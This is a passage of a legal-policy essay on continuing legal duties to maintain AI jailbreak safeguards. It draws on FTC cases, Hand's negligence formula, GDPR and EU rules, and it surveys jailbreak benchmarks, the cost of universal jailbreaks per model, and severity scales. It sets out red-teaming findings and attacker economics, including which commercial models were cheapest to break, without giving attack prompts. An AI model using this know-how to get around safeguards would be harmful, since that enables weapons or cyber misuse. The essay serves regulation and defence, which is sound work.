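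In five of the cases, the FTC treated the lack of a process for receiving and handling reports of security flaws as unreasonable in itself. If regulators applied this to AI, a company that answered a jailbreak report only with an automated reply would gain little by arguing that it never knew of the attack. In eleven complaints, the FTC faulted companies for not testing their own systems, so not knowing about an attack is a poor defence even if nobody reported it.

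This record is an uncertain guide to what the law requires. Complaints contain allegations, and nearly all the companies settled, so judges have rarely decided whether the FTC was right about a particular measure. The agency also brought only about two cases a year, and the warnings it relies on were typically years old by the time of the breach. It has been much easier to show that a company ignored a danger known since the 1990s than it would be to show that six days was too long to fix a new one.

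### Putting numbers on a reasonable precaution

The unfairness standard resembles negligence, and the best-known definition of negligence by an American judge is Learned Hand's in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man responsible for it was away. Hand reasoned that an owner has to take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L.

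Suppose a successful attack on a provider's filter would cause a loss of $200 million, and a fix that stops the attack completely costs $2 million a year. The formula requires the fix once the chance of a successful attack in a given year passes 1%, because the expected loss is then more than $2 million. At first the attack takes rare skill and the chance is 0.5%, so the expected loss is $1 million a year and the fix is not required. Then somebody publishes an easy version, and the chance rises to 5%. The expected loss is now $10 million a year, so the fix is required even though the filter and the price of the fix have not changed.

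Fixes are rarely complete, and many have side effects. The right-hand side therefore includes only the part of the loss that the fix would avoid, and the burden on the left includes what users lose from the side effects.

| Situation | Yearly cost of the fix | Yearly loss it avoids | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack takes rare skill (0.5% a year) | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| Attack is cheap (5% a year) | $2 million | $10 million | Yes |
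| Attack is cheap, and the fix stops half of the attempts | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Attack is cheap, and the fix stops a tenth of the attempts | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| Attack is cheap, and a complete fix also blocks harmless requests worth $9 million to users | $11 million | $10 million | No |

The same arithmetic applies to switching a service off while engineers work on a fix, but the risk in the days after a method is published can matter more than the yearly average. If the 5% chance is spread evenly over the year, the expected loss over six days is about $164,000, so a $1 million shutdown is not required. If attackers rush to use the method as soon as it is published, and the chance over those six days is 2%, the expected loss is $4 million and the shutdown is required.

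Courts are unlikely to calculate this precisely. Hand admitted in a later case that the quantities in his formula are hard to measure or even compare. The formula is still useful because it separates the factors that can change. Better attacks raise the probability of harm, a more capable model may raise the loss, and better defensive tools lower the burden of precautions. Each of these changes can create a duty that did not exist on the day of release.

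In an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, their crews would have heard the forecast and could have sought shelter, but most tug owners did not supply receivers. Hand still held the two tugs' owners responsible, because an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. So common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a company can follow it and still be negligent. The ruling depended on a suitable radio being affordable and fairly reliable.

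### What the companies knew, and when

The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which applies to financial companies other than banks, such as mortgage brokers, also accounts for the passage of time. Since June 2023, companies that do not monitor their systems continuously have had to commission a penetration test every year and check for known weaknesses every six months. They must also check again whenever they know, or have reason to know, of circumstances that may materially affect their security programme, and adjust the programme accordingly. Small companies with records on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the fixed testing schedule but not from the duty to adjust. A company that passed its test in March therefore cannot wait until the following March to check again if a relevant attack becomes public in June.

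The FTC's recent case against Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, depends heavily on dates. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc*, a security vendor gave the company a "C" in January 2020 and identified serious problems, including poor control over who could log in. In February 2021 the vendor found that the login problems were still there. In late December 2021 a hacker got in with the credentials of an employee who had left in April 2018 and took the data of more than 10.1 million students. The FTC alleged that readily available and fairly cheap measures would probably have prevented the breach or limited the damage.

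About 23 months passed between the first warning and the breach. *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (National Law Review, 2026) calls this gap central to the FTC's case, because written warnings that nobody acts on are clear evidence of unreasonable conduct. Not hiring a vendor, so that no such warnings exist, would give a company little protection, because the FTC also complains about missing tests. The company would also miss flaws it could have fixed cheaply.

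Using a former employee's login takes no new technique, so Illuminate's protection was poor for years before the breach and did not weaken because attacks improved. The case is better evidence of how the FTC treats a slow response to a warning, and the order shows what the agency now requires.

The FTC finalized that order on 5 June 2026. It requires Illuminate to test its safeguards every year, scan for weaknesses every four months, and repeat both after a serious incident. It also bars login codes sent to employees and contractors by text message or telephone. Illuminate may use a widely adopted alternative that is at least as secure, but only with the FTC's written approval. This provision allows the technical requirement to be updated without reopening the whole order.

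The provision most relevant to weakening safeguards is more general. It requires Illuminate to evaluate and adjust its programme in light of better methods of protection, or of anything it has reason to know may affect "any of its individual safeguards". A published attack would clearly count. The order sets no deadline for this adjustment apart from the yearly review, and this provision is the most open to the objection that succeeded for LabMD. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the order lasts ten years instead of the usual twenty. The shorter term halves both the time in which the order's specific measures can become outdated and the time in which anyone checks the programme.

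Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad, ran a service for moving digital assets between blockchains. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, its managers had several warnings. Months before hackers attacked the service, an engineer told the chief executive that the company was rushing out code without proper testing. A potential business partner warned that upgrades were risky, and a senior engineer proposed "circuit breakers" to stop suspicious transfers. On 21 June 2022 the company released new code with a serious flaw. Hackers found the flaw on 1 August, others copied them, and within hours they had emptied the service of about $186 million.

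The flaw was only about six weeks old, so this was not decay either, but it shows that the remedy for decay can also do harm. Illusory had written the new code in response to a security audit, and made its protection far worse while trying to improve it. A rule that rewards the fastest possible update may produce more accidents of this kind. A careful company has to test a fix before releasing it, even though the old weakness remains open during testing.

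The FTC's proposed order against Illusory, published in December 2025, deals with this problem by requiring systems that carry out irreversible actions, such as transferring funds, to have a quick way to pause or limit those actions until a remedy is ready. If that is technically infeasible, the responsible executive must certify this to the FTC under penalty of perjury and explain why. The exception allows for real technical limits but makes it risky to claim false ones. Pausing also gives engineers time to test a fix, which may be the best way to resolve the conflict between speed and care.

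### The European duty and the burden of proof

Article 32 of the GDPR uses factors similar to those in Hand's formula, including the cost of a measure and the likelihood and severity of the harm. It is more explicit about time, because it lists regular testing and evaluation of safeguards among the measures to use where appropriate. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires an organisation to have appropriate measures in place both when it decides how to process personal data and "at the time of the processing itself". Showing that a design was adequate in March is therefore not enough to establish compliance for data that the organisation is still processing in June.

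In its judgment on the Bulgarian tax authority (C-340/21), the EU Court of Justice also described how a national court should examine security measures. The national court must first identify the risks of a breach and their possible consequences, then assess whether the measures suited those risks. It must examine the substance of the measures and how the organisation applied them, so a written policy alone is not enough. The organisation has some freedom in choosing its measures, but a judge can review the choice.

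The biggest practical difference from US law is the burden of proof. A successful attack does not prove a breach of duty in either system, but in an unfairness case the FTC has to prove that the security was unreasonable, whereas the GDPR puts the burden on the organisation. When attacks improve quickly, most of the evidence is inside the company, in test results, incoming reports and records of who decided what. Poor records make the FTC's case harder to prove, but they leave a company struggling to meet its own burden under the GDPR, which therefore gives companies a stronger reason to write down what they knew and why they waited.

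Article 32 protects only personal data, so it covers only part of what AI safeguards do. It may apply if a jailbreak makes a model reveal private information about someone, but a jailbreak that makes the model explain how to build a weapon may not involve personal data at all.

### Claims that were once true

A company can take every reasonable precaution and still break the law by describing its safeguards wrongly. Under US law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that better protection was affordable. This rule can therefore be stricter than the duty of reasonable security when safeguards weaken over time. For example, the claim "our filter blocks requests for dangerous help" may be true in March but false once an attack gets past the filter on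 10 June. People who read the claim in July are misled even if no fix exists yet.

The FTC's 2014 case against the messaging app Snapchat looks at first like an example of such a change. Snapchat told users that their photos and videos would disappear forever once a timer ran out, but recipients could keep them in several ways, including with third-party apps that people had downloaded millions of times. The FTC alleged that Snapchat kept making the promise after a security researcher warned the company.

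But Snapchat's promise was probably never true as worded, because a recipient could always have photographed the screen with another camera. At first it was still a fair description of what usually happened, but that changed as the other apps spread. So the attacks made an existing falsehood more important and much easier to prove. Absolute promises about safeguards tend to have this problem, since the weakness usually exists before anybody finds it.

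The video-calling company Zoom is a simpler case. It advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which means that only the people in a call can read its contents. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had been making such claims since at least 2016 while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. For ordinary meetings, the claim was already false when Zoom made it, regardless of whether attacks later improved. Wright and Hamin leave the case out of their analysis of reasonable security because whether Zoom described its encryption correctly does not depend on what a careful company would have done.

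Neither case settles how the law treats a claim that was true when first made. A company probably makes the claim again each time it shows it to a new customer, so it should correct or withdraw the claim once it knows of the attack. An archived, dated press release is safer than a sentence on the current product page. It is less clear whether a company gets a few days to investigate before it has to change the page, although a regulator would have little reason to pursue a company that acted promptly.

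Companies can avoid much of the trouble by wording their security claims carefully. Anthropic reported how often its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one technique in a test, and a different attack a month later does not make that result false. The result could still mislead if a company advertised it as evidence of current protection. By contrast, Illusory's social media account quoted the chief executive as declaring "We're secure... period", with no date, method or limit. The FTC did not need to prove when that sentence became false, because it alleged that Illusory's advertising as a whole promised secure development practices that the company did not have.

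A security claim that refers to a moving standard can become false even without a successful attack. Illuminate told a charter school in New York that it had designed its practices to meet or exceed "private industry best practices". If a company says this and doesn't improve its practices, the claim can become false as its competitors improve theirs. The legal risk may lead AI providers to say as little as possible about their safeguards, which would leave customers with less information. A dated test result with its limits stated is safer for the provider than a general claim about best practices, and much more useful to the customer.

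### How far the doctrine fits AI

Some principles from the data security cases apply easily to AI safeguards. A provider could hardly argue that it lacks notice because no regulation names its type of filter, since Wyndham lost with a similar argument. The fact that a criminal caused the harm would not be a complete defence either, because the hackers in the data cases were also criminals. The injured person need not be the provider's customer. Illuminate's customers were schools, but the FTC based its case on injury to students. A person shown in a fake intimate image is in a somewhat similar position, with no contract with the provider and no way to check the safeguard.

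A hacker who steals records is usually an outsider, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a user with a valid account. If that user is the only person harmed, the provider can argue that the injury was reasonably avoidable. The argument is much weaker if the user is a child or in a mental health crisis, and it fails if the victim is someone else.

The evidence that the FTC relies on is also uneven for AI. Expert warnings are plentiful because researchers constantly publish new jailbreaks. If every paper counted as a warning, a provider would be on notice of nearly every attack, and the foreseeability requirement would exclude very little. A more sensible test would consider whether an attack works on the provider's own system and how much harm it makes possible. Earlier attacks, by contrast, are harder to learn from when companies keep the reports private.

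The AI industry has little established security practice. Standard practices in data security, such as installing updates and removing old accounts, developed over decades, while the leading AI companies still differ widely in how hard their models are to break. A court could treat the best of them as proof that more is possible, and *The T.J. Hooper* would support requiring more than most companies do. But Hand's reasoning in that case relied on radios that tug owners could buy. A classifier that works well for one company may depend on that company's model, data and staff, so a smaller provider may be unable to buy an equivalent.

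The hardest problem is a known flaw with no complete fix. In both the Illuminate and the Illusory complaints, the FTC alleged that readily available and relatively cheap measures would have prevented or reduced the harm. It could not honestly allege that about jailbreaks in general, since nobody knows how to stop them all. The duty still applies, because a company can be negligent for leaving out a partial measure. The company may be able to limit who can use a feature, watch more closely for misuse, or pause the feature until engineers have a better answer. The rows on partial fixes in the table show why some of these measures will be required and others not. Under the formula, the provider would have to withdraw a feature in the extreme case where its expected harm exceeds its whole value.

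An order requiring an AI provider to maintain "reasonable protection against jailbreaks" would clearly be vulnerable to an objection like LabMD's. A court could more easily enforce an order to test the system against newly published attacks, record the results, and restrict a named feature if the failure rate exceeds a stated limit. Such an order would specify what the company has to do without prescribing a defensive technique, and the list of attacks could grow over time.

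Even then, someone has to estimate the probability in Hand's formula. There is a long history of breaches to draw on for stolen records, but very little for the most serious misuse of AI. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and experts put the yearly chance somewhere between 0.001% and 0.1%. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $10 million a year, so a $2 million fix is clearly unnecessary at the low end and clearly required at the high end. To argue for either end of the range, lawyers will need evidence of how often attacks on the filter succeed and how much skill they take.

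## Measuring whether a safeguard is still adequate

A court or regulator needs test results to estimate the chance that someone will get past a filter. Testers can measure several properties of a safeguard, and each helps answer a different legal question.

| Measure | What testers record | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of attempted attacks that get a harmful answer | Does the safeguard reduce the harm enough? |
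| Cost of an attack | Money or expert time needed to find an attack that works | How many people could do this, and so how likely was the harm? |
| Breadth | Range of harmful requests that one attack unlocks | How large could the loss be? |
| Wrongly blocked requests | Share of harmless requests that the filter refuses | Would a stricter filter have been too great a burden? |

In Hand's formula, the cost of an attack affects the probability P, breadth affects the loss L, and wrongly blocked requests affect the burden B. The success rate is the most widely used of the four measures and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks and ten succeed. If those ten work on almost any request, a criminal needs only one of them, so the safeguard is weaker than the 1% success rate makes it look.

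A filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first three measures, so they mean little without the fourth. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, meaning mostly harmless requests that it blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. It set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A provider can widen the margin before an assessment and narrow it afterwards, so an assessor should record all four measures on the same day and with the same settings.

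### Why passing old attacks proves little

The simplest test is to run a list of known attacks and count how many work. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that defences which looked robust against a fixed list have repeatedly failed once attackers tailored their methods to the defence.

A safeguard may also pass a test only because the provider has seen the list of attacks. Providers block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, but the idea behind an attack often still works in a new form. Developers can train a model on a public test until it passes, without making the model harder to break in other ways.

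Failing a test against old attacks is much more informative than passing one. If a filter lets through attacks that were public a year before its release, the provider can hardly claim they were unforeseeable. Such a test can therefore help to prove a breach, but it does little to prove compliance. In the five-date case, a pass on 1 March against the previous year's attacks would be almost no evidence that the safeguard could stop the stranger's attack in June. A lawyer questioning the assessor should ask whether the testers knew which defence they faced and could change their approach when an attack failed.

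### FAR.AI's tests in July 2026

The largest recent comparison of leading commercial models is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 different attacks. A computer picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. The team tried the attacks on four leading models in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

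Each area had 72 harmful requests. To limit the number of runs, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where fewer than half got a harmful answer. The remaining attacks had to get harmful answers to at least half of another 24 requests before the team tried them on the full set. The team called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54 of an area's 72 requests (75%).

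| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 per area if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 per area if one exists |

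The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be explained by the choice of method. Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs under many assumptions, and the ranking stayed the same. This is strong evidence that Grok's and Gemini's safeguards fell behind the state of the art in July 2026. But random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in either model, so a provider can be behind in one area and not in another.

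The dollar amounts are much less firm. The $58 is what the team spent on Grok divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. A criminal needs only one, and many of the 63 may be variations on a single idea. A second method corrects for this and puts the cost for Grok at between $102 and $206 in the four areas where random search succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok's weakest area. All these amounts assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they allow comparisons between models but are not market prices. A legislator who wants to set a minimum cost for breaking a safeguard has to specify how to calculate it.

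Results with no successful attacks need the most careful interpretation. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. The $14,200 figure comes from similar reasoning and covers only the kind of attack tested. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because they cost more to run, but it notes that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. An attack that worked on 53 of the 72 requests also would not have counted as universal, even though one dangerous answer may be enough to hurt somebody.

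On 600 answers that people had labelled, the automated judges used for scoring missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. The judges did not check whether the dangerous information was correct. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that capable models lose little accuracy when jailbroken, so a provider should not assume the answers will be wrong.

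*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) did find weaknesses in Fable 5. It used an AI model as the attacker, with no human expert involved, and found failures in every category of harm within days. Successful attacks usually took only one or two steps. These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, because a model can resist every universal jailbreak on a list and still fail against attacks on particular requests. It is therefore accurate to describe the July result as "none found", but not as "secure".

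### A minimum standard made of known attacks

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. The standard requires a provider to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the level on defences that several leading companies had already publicly described and deployed.

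Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. But they claim that a model that fails it lacks state-of-the-art security, because its provider could have prevented the failure with methods that competitors already use. Hand made a similar argument about the tugs without radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

The label "state of the art" overstates this level. On the German scale from the Kalkar decision, a defence that several companies already use is closer to "generally accepted rules of technology", the lowest of the three levels. A provider that meets this level could still fall short of a rule that requires the best protection available.

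Timm and colleagues write that companies can meet the standard simply by adopting known defences, but they also attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement. A small company that fails the standard could fairly say that it cannot buy that experience, though this excuse would be hard to accept from Google or SpaceXAI.

FAR.AI intends to revise the standard as attacks and defences develop, and it has left adaptive attacks for later versions. Revisions keep the minimum requirements from going out of date, but they complicate any law that refers to the standard. A law that names Version 1.0 fixes the requirements as they stood in July 2026. If the law names "the current version", a private organisation can change what companies must do without a vote by legislators. A compromise would be to treat failure under the version in force on the date compliance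 is judged as evidence of a breach, which the provider can try to rebut.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes standard tests for AI. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives a model each harmful request twice, once in plain words and once inside a known attack. The difference between the two rates of unsafe answers shows how much of the failure the attack caused. A regulator could use this comparison to distinguish a safeguard that attackers defeat from one that never worked on plainly worded requests.

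The test used 264 requests in eleven categories, including hate, self-harm and privacy, which FAR.AI's test does not cover. Across eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The increase varied widely between categories. For violent crime, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a test that used only plain requests would have understated the share under attack by a factor of about ten.

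All eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results can't confirm or contradict FAR.AI's ranking of commercial services. Maple and colleagues report an average over known attacks, which helps estimate how well a model resists common misuse. FAR.AI instead looks for any single attack that works broadly, which is a better guide to what a determined criminal could do.

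The most useful lesson for lawyers is how uncertain the percentages are. Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels and found that it had passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. If the second error rate applied to the whole benchmark, the judge would have reported at least 37.9% unsafe answers even for a perfect model. It reported far fewer, so the error rates must differ between the labelled sample and the full test, and subtracting the sample's error rates would not correct the results. The team warns against treating the percentages as precise and relies on comparisons between models instead.

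A rule that allowed at most a 5% failure rate would be hard to enforce with such a judge, because the provider could defend an estimate within the limit and the regulator could defend one above it. People would have to check enough of the answers by hand to settle the disagreement.

Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers with an attack than without one. They may have recognised the attacks, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. If they failed to understand, their apparent resistance could disappear when the provider improves the model.

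A regulator also cannot infer a trend from successive versions of the benchmark. The average gap was 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version and is 7.57 in the current one, but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, they needed ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another. That comparison concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found the same models much easier to break on other subjects.

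*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that tests AI systems by attacking them, gives a similar range between companies, from about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models to about five hours for others. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

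The step from seven hours to six is not evidence of a decline, because the systems and the requests differed. The figures do show that a skilled professional can break some of the best-defended systems in a working day, though AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

If an expert charges $300 an hour, six hours cost $1,800, compared with FAR.AI's figure of $14,200. The two figures may concern different models, and they certainly concern different attackers, since Davies's team can invent new attacks and FAR.AI's test could not. For a wealthy attacker, the main obstacle is probably finding one of the few people with the skill, and a price in dollars understates that difficulty.

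### Rating a single jailbreak

A regulator that learns of a new jailbreak needs to know how much it matters. Anthropic published a draft scale for this after a dispute over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

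- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which an assessor may raise, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

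Scores on two of the axes depend on the date. Discoverability can rise from zero to the maximum score on the day a technique becomes public. In the five-date case, the technique became public four days before the provider heard of the attack.

Capability gain can also fall over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe because it would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects it. The model's output is essentially the same in both cases, and only the other tools have changed.

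A safeguard can also become more adequate without changing, at least for a particular kind of output. An assessor should date every rating and name the tools used for comparison, or a later reader won't know what "severe" meant. A court that judges a 2021 incident against today's tools would excuse a failure that was serious at the time.

Because the baseline includes other widely available AI models, one company's weak safeguards lower the rating of a jailbreak at another. If Grok gives the same help for $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little for an attacker. The lower rating fairly reflects the extra harm, but if every provider reasons this way, none has a reason to fix the problem first. A legislator who adopted such a scale could prevent this by excluding other jailbroken models from the baseline.

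### Who does the grading

Under the draft scale, a provider could rate jailbreaks of its own product. The rule against lowering the total helps less than it seems to, because the provider also chooses the component scores. Whether an output "significantly accelerates" an expert is a matter of judgement, and a low score may spare the company an expensive fix or an awkward conversation with a regulator.

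There are still good reasons to involve the provider. It has the usage records, knows how the defence works, and can compare the protected model with an unprotected copy that outsiders might not be allowed to access. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore assigns the developer to document the evidence but recommends that third parties gather or check it. Maple and colleagues likewise want verification to rest on stored evidence and independent review rather than on a developer's word alone.

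Outside testers have connections to the companies too. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct factual errors. One contributor to the MLCommons benchmark works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models tested are Google's. A court would expect an expert witness to disclose such connections, even though they don't show that the results are biased. The most important step is probably to stop the provider from choosing both the attacks and the pass mark.

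A good independent test has to stay secret. MLCommons withholds its attacks and the details of its scoring system so that criminals can't use them and developers can't train for them. But a company facing a fine because of such a test must be able to challenge it. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors, and a court could give the company's experts access on similar confidential terms.

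### Working out a review date

Even a sound test shows only how well a safeguard works that day, so a rule also needs to set a date for the next test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) offers a starting point. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. In the paper's example, testers record how much time they need to get harmful requests answered. The developer then estimates how many would-be criminals would spend that much time and how much harm would follow. The developer has to act before the estimate crosses the limit.

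The developer in this example keeps testing after release and always looks one month ahead, assuming it can fix a problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in. A regulator without a detailed model of harm can use a cruder version of this method with three numbers: the current cost of breaking the safeguard, the lowest cost the regulator will accept, and how fast the cost is falling.

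Suppose breaking a filter costs $80,000 today, the floor is $10,000, and the cost halves every four months while the filter stays the same. The cost will be $40,000 after four months, $20,000 after eight and $10,000 after twelve, so a review is due within 12 months. In general:

months until review = halving time × log₂(cost today ÷ floor)

Here the cost today is eight times the floor, so it has to halve three times to reach the floor. At four months per halving, that takes twelve months. The table shows how this time changes with the assumptions.

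| Assumption | Months until the cost reaches the floor |
|---|---|
| As above | 12 |
| The true cost is half the measured one ($40,000) | 8 |
| The cost halves every three months | 9 |
| Both of these | 6 |
| The floor is $30,000 | just under 6 |

If the estimate is twice the true cost, the cost will always reach the floor one halving time sooner than predicted, which here is four months. A cautious regulator would therefore set the review at eight months, or earlier if the provider needs time to build a fix before the cost reaches the floor.

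In practice, errors can be much larger than a factor of two. In FAR.AI's test, the typical cost of breaking Gemini ranged from $285 to about $3,300, depending on how efficiently the hypothetical attacker screened out weak attacks. If the cost halves every four months, it would take about 14 months to fall from the higher figure to the lower one, which is longer than the whole review period. The measurement should therefore assume an efficient attacker.

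The floor is a policy choice, and the last row shows how much that choice matters. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. With a floor of $10,000, there would be months before the review when many such people could afford to defeat the filter. If the rule is meant to keep them out, $30,000 is the more logical floor.

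The halving time is the least certain of the three numbers. AISI's comparisons don't provide it because they cover different systems. A provider could estimate it by keeping an unchanged copy of the model and filter and having testers attack the copy every few months with the latest methods. If a successful attack costs $80,000 in March and $40,000 in July, the halving time is four months. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, so the regulator should recalculate the date after each new measurement.

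### Why a date is not enough

The formula assumes that the cost falls smoothly, which is reasonable while attackers improve their methods gradually. But the cost can drop suddenly when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because finding one may take $80,000 of work and copying it from a website costs almost nothing.

In the five-date case, suppose an assessor measured the cost at $80,000 on 1 March. The formula predicts a cost of about $45,000 on 10 June, but the stranger publishes the attack that day and the cost for everyone else drops to a few dollars. A review the following March would come nearly nine months after the harm, and even a review on the cautious date, 1 November, would be more than four months late.

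In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues allows for sudden failures like this by requiring the developer to estimate how much harm could occur over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. If that harm alone would exceed the threshold, the developer can't rely on reacting quickly and needs some other protection from the start.

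A rule should therefore require a new test after certain events, even if no test is scheduled. These events should include the publication of a working attack and a credible private report of one. In October 2024 AISI said that the discovery of new ways around safeguards was a reason to test again, as were significant changes to the system, such as connecting a model to web search. Even a small update can weaken a safeguard. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that resistance to attack improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of the gain disappeared in the minor update to Fable 5.1.

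Jailbreak prices on criminal markets could serve as another trigger. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example buys jailbreaks there if they become cheap enough for a novice. A provider that tracked these prices could see the cost of an attack approaching the floor, possibly before anyone publishes the method.

Event triggers work only if somebody notices the event. If a criminal group finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, no review is triggered. The same is true if attack tools improve slowly, without a single publication that marks the change. A fixed review date, like the expiry date on a certificate, means someone has to check the safeguard even when nothing seems to have happened.

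## Keeping a safeguard current after release

When somebody notices a new attack, the provider has to learn of it, judge how serious it is, limit the harm at once, fix the safeguard, test the fix, and tell the people who need to know. Lawyers call an obligation to keep doing this after release a continuing duty. Few laws cover the whole sequence, and some of the newest AI laws require little more than the last step.

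### Which laws require a fix

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, covers the most steps. It allows a product on the market only if the manufacturer also has adequate procedures for handling vulnerabilities. The manufacturer has to remedy vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly and give researchers an address for reports. These duties last for a support period, normally at least five years. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027. Until then, a manufacturer has to report certain flaws under the Act but does not have to fix them.

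It is debatable whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability in this sense. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harm to people other than the user. But the Act's requirements mostly protect the product and the data in it. An attack that makes an AI assistant hand over its owner's files therefore fits well, while one that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon fits badly because it damages nobody's system or data. The Act may also exclude a chatbot that people reach only through a website, since it covers online services mainly where a product needs them to work.

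Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate large-scale risks. A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply. Providers that sign its Safety and Security chapter promise to keep their safeguards appropriate throughout the model's life, including against jailbreaking, and to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are no longer acceptable. These providers therefore have to act if a new attack makes the risk unacceptable, but there is no deadline.

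The provider also has a large say in what is acceptable. The Code, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do. They may also use other measurements, but a level that depends only on the model's abilities stays the same when the filter gets weaker.

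Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still complies. Article 72 requires only monitoring, but under Article 20 a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Both duties will take effect only once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

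California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law does not require them to fix jailbreaks, so whether a developer must fix one depends on its own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. METR found that nine of twelve company policies set conditions for halting deployment, but these conditions concern models that become dangerous before their safeguards are ready and do not clearly cover released models whose safeguards have weakened. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a specific promise, such as fixing every universal jailbreak within a week, would become enforceable.

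| Rule | Must the provider fix the safeguard? | What must it report, and how fast? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, without delay, during the support period | Exploited flaws: warning in 24 hours, full notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | Reporting: 11 September 2026. Fixing: 11 December 2027 |
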